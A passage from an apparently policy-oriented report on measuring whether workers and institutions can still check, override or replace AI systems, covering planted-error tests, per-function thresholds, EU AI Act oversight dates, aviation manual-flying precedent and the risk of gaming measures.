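| Planted errors | Whether reviewers catch mistakes | Months to years | Monthly | Moderate | Employers | Hard, if reviewers cannot recognise the tests |
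| Tests without AI | What people can do alone | Months to years | Yearly | High | Nobody yet, in most occupations | Moderate: people can practise beforehand |
| General skill surveys | Reading, arithmetic and problem solving | Short, because results come late | Every 4 to 11 years | High | Governments and the OECD | Hard |
| Hiring and staffing | The future supply of experts | 5 to 20 years | Monthly | Low | Employers and payroll companies | Moderate: employers can relabel jobs |
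| Restoration drills | Whether an institution can work without AI | Until the next long outage | Yearly | High | Employers | Moderate: staff can rehearse |
| Contributions to public knowledge | Whether people still add to shared sources | Years | Monthly | Low | Mostly public | Easy: AI can write the posts |
| Debate scores and forecasting experiments | How well people reason and how independently they judge | Unknown | Yearly | Moderate | Public records and contest organisers | Easy for speeches, hard for forecasts |

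Most of the cheap, frequent measures are easy to manipulate and are weak evidence of skill. They are most useful for deciding where to run expensive tests. For example, if an agency has stopped hiring junior staff and its caseworkers now spend two minutes on each case instead of ten, it should be among the first to test its staff without AI.

### What could start within a year

Most agencies could begin with their own staff. They could record overrides and the time available per case, and count the people who have done each critical task unaided in the past year. They could also plant errors in a few offices and hold one drill. Statistical offices could add payroll figures and counts of contributions to public websites.

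Asking employers what they do to maintain their workers' skills also takes little time. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, planned to ask airlines in its *SAFO Survey for Training* how they had responded to its advice on manual flying. It expected 324 responses of 20 minutes each, or 108 hours of respondents' time in total.

Unaided tests of whole occupations would probably take two or three years to set up, because somebody has to write the test cases and recruit a representative sample. A yearly panel of the general population would take about as long. Delay would harm these two measures most, because they need a baseline.

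Governments would probably need legislation to get data on how hospitals, courts and ministries use AI. AI companies hold much of this data, and they have little commercial reason to study whether people are losing skills. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found that technical documents published by seven leading AI developers between 2022 and 2025 gave far less attention to deskilling and addiction than to hate speech or cyberattacks. Its keyword search of titles and abstracts found no papers on deskilling at the leading technical AI conferences, though such a search will miss some work. Anthropic's trial with programmers shows that a company may study the problem voluntarily, but a company can also stop publishing such studies, so a government that depended on the data would want a legal right to it.

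Insurance regulation offers a partial model. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, American insurance regulators can ask companies for an inventory of their AI systems and records of how they monitor those systems. By March 2026, 12 states were piloting a common tool for gathering this information. The tool is designed to protect customers, so regulators would have to add questions about staff skills.

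### Why a single index can hide a failure

Ministers and journalists would probably prefer one number. Suppose a statistical office scores the four parts of capacity from 0 to 1 and gives individual competence, public knowledge and deliberation 0.9 each, but institutional know-how only 0.3. The average is:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.75

A country that scored 0.75 on all four parts would get the same result without any failure. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises low scores more heavily, but it is still 0.68 for the country with the failure. A minister could not tell from either figure that the country's institutions could not take over from AI.

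Trends in the average can mislead even more. If all four scores start at 0.8, and three rise to 0.95 while know-how falls to 0.4, the average rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.81. The office could give know-how more weight, but there is no evidence for choosing the weights, and a government under pressure could choose weights that made its results look better. Publishing only the lowest score would reveal the decline in know-how, but that score would fluctuate with the sampling error of the noisiest measure.

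Strength in one part of a government's decision-making capacity doesn't necessarily make up for weakness in another. A ministry with brilliant staff can't restart a water plant by hand if nobody recorded how the valves work.

### Setting a threshold for each function

The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each function that people must be able to check or take back, working backwards from the harm that would be tolerable. Suppose a benefits office can accept one undetected error per 100 cases, and its AI errs in three. Its reviewers then have to catch at least two-thirds of the errors:

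required detection rate = 1 − (tolerable missed errors ÷ AI errors) = 1 − (1 ÷ 3) ≈ 67%

If the AI is later used on harder cases and gets five in 100 wrong, the required rate rises to 80%, so reviewers who were good enough before may no longer be. A flood-warning service might instead require at least four people who have issued a warning unaided in the past year, and an ambulance service might require that it can switch to manual dispatch within a few minutes.

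Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest stricter oversight where a task is critical or its effects are hard to undo. They also ask how many AI agents one expert can reliably supervise without excessive fatigue. An agency could test this by planting errors, gradually increasing the number of agents per supervisor, and setting its limit where the detection rate falls below the requirement.

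Some functions have no natural threshold. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a possible tipping point in public knowledge, but nobody knows where it is. For such measures, a government could commit to investigating after a fall of a set size, such as a 30% drop in new case reports from doctors, without claiming that 30% is the tipping point.

### RAND's proposals

Moon and Boudreaux recommend a different kind of threshold, a minimum human presence in the coalitions that can settle a decision. The minimum would vary across high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track the human share of these coalitions over time and to test whether human decision-making could be restored.

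Finally, they propose "agency evaluations", where agency means people's ability to make their own choices. Developers already test whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These evaluations would test whether the model reduces the number of people involved in decisions, influences the outcomes, or shapes which options people see. In June 2026, Boudreaux told RAND that the team was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess each new model.

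An audit at release could catch some problems early, such as a model that tends to leave good options off its shortlists. It could not measure workers' loss of skill, which takes months to develop and depends on how each workplace uses the model. To measure that, auditors would have to return to the same workplaces after a year or two.

A rule requiring a minimum number of people can also be met without effective checking. The EU's AI Act already contains such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, though it does not apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that nobody will be allowed to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their errors are unrelated, only 9% get through. If both trust the software, their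 errors coincide and up to 30% get through, so the second person adds nothing. A participation rule therefore also needs a test of whether the people involved detect errors. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

### Oversight duties in Europe and the United States

For high-risk AI in general, Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late and compliance was more burdensome than expected.

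| AI systems | Date the oversight duty applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A ministry that installs a stand-alone system in 2027, before the December date, could use it until August 2030 without meeting the oversight duty if it did not significantly change the design.

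Even in full force, Article 14 would not produce the measurements a government needs. It requires that overseers be able to override the system, but it does not require anyone to measure how often they catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias would be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The 2026 amendments also weakened a related duty. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

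Regulators could still use the law to ask for detection rates as evidence that oversight is effective, and the European Commission could recommend this in the guidelines it has to write on applying the high-risk rules.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, advises organisations in its voluntary playbook for managing AI risks to document how much oversight people provide, and to keep statistics on overrides, reported errors, complaints and the outcomes of disputes. These records would be a good start, but the override rate is ambiguous unless the organisation also plants errors. NIST separately recommends practising the response to AI incidents and measuring system downtime. An organisation that does this could add a restoration drill at little extra cost.

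Spatola notes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector rules, including the White House's policy framework and new state bills. If legislators rely on it this heavily, they should at least require agencies to test whether it works.

### Manual flying as a precedent

Aviation has the longest experience of keeping people in practice at work that machines usually do. American airline pilots have to perform some manoeuvres by hand in training, such as recovering from a stall. The regulator, the FAA, only encourages manual practice on ordinary flights. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights, when conditions allow.

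European regulators are more cautious. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, agrees in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that constant automation may erode flying skills, but calls for a careful assessment of when pilots should practise manual flying with passengers aboard. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. By giving pilots from different airlines the same unannounced simulator test, regulators could begin to learn how much practice preserves a skill, though other differences between the airlines could also affect the results.

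The American experience also shows that advice is weak when nobody checks whether it is followed. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had urged airlines in 2013 to promote manual flying but had not checked whether pilots were doing more of it. The auditors cited a 2010 study in which pilots needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet FAA standards, but their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns. One round of tests cannot show whether the pilots' skills had declined, but scores this low would have justified a second round.

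### What it costs to reserve work for people

Other professions could reserve a share of their cases for people to decide without AI. Take the inspectors from the earlier example, who judge 90% of cases correctly with AI and 80% without it. If they decide 5% of cases unaided, their overall accuracy falls to 89.5%, adding 50 errors per 10,000 cases. If an unaided case takes 30 minutes and an assisted one takes ten, their workload also rises by 10%.

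Reserving cases for practice may keep inspectors good at catching the AI's errors. In that example, losing practice lowered assisted accuracy from 90% to 85%. Reserving 5% of cases would prevent more errors than it caused if it avoided even one of those five points of decline. Nobody has measured how much decline it would avoid, however, and it causes more errors as AI improves. With an AI that raised accuracy to 99%, it would cause 95 extra errors per 10,000 cases.

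These errors affect real people, so an agency should not reserve cases for staff to decide without AI when a mistake could kill someone. It could use closed cases or simulators instead. In other cases, staff could record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes more time, but it gives them practice without giving up the AI's help or reducing accuracy. Boudreaux does something similar, writing down ideas before consulting a model for fear of accepting whatever it offers.

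Insurance Thought Leadership proposes sorting decisions into those AI may make, those it may only assist with, and those reserved for people because they involve values, precedent or serious consequences. This sorting is useful, but it is not meant to give people practice. A profession that reserved only its rarest and hardest decisions for people would leave juniors with no routine cases to learn from.

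### When a measure becomes a target

People judged by a measure have a reason to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Suppose an AI errs in 3% of cases, and an agency orders reviewers to override at least 5% of the AI's recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 500 of 10,000 recommendations at random meets the target, but catches only about 15 of the 300 errors and rejects about 485 correct recommendations.

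The FAA's guidance advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill, and suggests adding unexpected scenarios.

Yet measures with no consequences can fail too. The 2016 audit reported that the experts behind a study of pilot monitoring believed pilots will concentrate on the skills that examiners evaluate. A government could use this effect by attaching consequences to some tests, provided it kept others only for monitoring. For example, examiners might certify each reviewer once a year, while an outside body planted errors in a random sample of offices and published only the averages. If certification scores rose and the outside results did not, staff would probably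 be learning to pass the test without getting better at catching errors.

### What an alarm would trigger

Switching off the AI is usually the wrong response to evidence of lost skill. If caseworkers can no longer decide claims well on their own, removing the system makes decisions worse immediately. An agency would have to rebuild the skill before switching the system off.

When an indicator raises an alarm, the agency could first check it with a different kind of measure, since most alarms from a single noisy test will be false. If a test without AI confirmed that staff had lost decision-making ability, the agency would stop extending AI to new tasks, give reviewers fewer cases and more practice, and test them again after a few months. It would return decisions to people only as they became able to make them. If nobody could still supervise a dangerous system, the agency might have to close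 the service temporarily.

Each step needs somebody with the authority to take it. The agency's head can change workloads and training. A sector regulator can order an unwilling hospital or bank to do the same. A body that gains nothing from delegation, such as a national audit office, should take the measurements and report them to parliament as well as to ministers. Otherwise the managers who saved money by introducing AI would decide whether it had done harm.

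Regulators also need to decide in advance how severe a decline must be before they make action mandatory. In 2025 EASA judged that the erosion of manual flying skills did not warrant a binding safety directive and issued recommendations instead. That may well have been the right decision, but a government that had published its thresholds beforehand would find it harder to choose the milder response just because it was convenient.

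Some alarms should depend on events instead of scores. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends closer review after a major change to the model, a jump in overrides or complaints, or a new product. Adopting an AI system could also trigger a review. ACUS (2024), a draft report for the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, urges agencies to consider what they may lose by relying on AI, including their expertise. The best time to consider this is before installation, when the agency can still test its staff for a baseline.

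### Existing trackers

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* was created to monitor gradual disempowerment. It collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. By its own description, it tracks AI's influence, which differs from what people can still do without AI.

The anonymous AI Dominance Monitor gives a score, with 61 to 85 labelled high and 86 to 100 critical. An AI model does the analysis. The score has the weaknesses of any single index, and a tracker of human dependence on AI should not depend on an AI's judgement unless people regularly check that judgement.

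Official monitoring is moving closer to measuring human decision-making capacity. According to RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment includes human factors and large-scale impacts among its six categories. But governments still have no regular data series that combines tests of people working without AI, staffing levels and drill results, nor any commitment to act on such data.

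### Preserving the wrong skills

Monitoring could keep obsolete skills alive. A monitoring office in 1980, for example, might have spent years worrying about the decline of slide-rule skills. Officials who had a good test of manual bookkeeping would want to keep using it, because changing the test would make new results hard to compare with old ones, and professions would welcome a reason to protect their jobs.

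This is a drawback of long-running measures. The office could reduce it by listing functions instead of techniques. For example, it could test whether engineers can tell that a bridge design is unsafe, and let them use any ordinary tools they like. It could also review the list every five years and drop any function unless someone shows what would go wrong if no human could perform it. Some skills would fail that review, and people should be free to lose them.

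Deciding who draws up the list is a harder problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite the political scientist Deborah Stone's point that defining a problem is a political act. Experts would tend to choose skills that experts have. They might test radiologists every year and never check whether tenants could still challenge an automated eviction notice. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could nominate functions and vote on the final list, with experts advising on how each could fail. This would reduce the experts' power, though the panel would still depend on them for much of its information.

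### Competition

The most serious objection is that governments would ignore the warnings. A company that reserves 5% of its work for people pays for it now, while its rivals don't, and a country may fear falling behind another that delegates everything. The EU postponed its oversight rules and softened its training duty, both partly because of the burden on companies, which suggests that governments tend to favor competitiveness in such conflicts.

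Common rules can remove part of the disadvantage. American airlines don't lose business to domestic rivals by training pilots to recover from a stall, because all of them have to do it. No authority can impose such rules on all countries, but a country that prepares still gets some of the benefits itself. If its hospitals can work through a long outage or a cyberattack, it is better off even if no other country prepares. That gives governments a selfish reason to pay for drills and unaided tests in essential services. They have much less reason to slow delegation across the rest of the economy, where the gains are immediate and any loss of capacity would fall largely on a later government.
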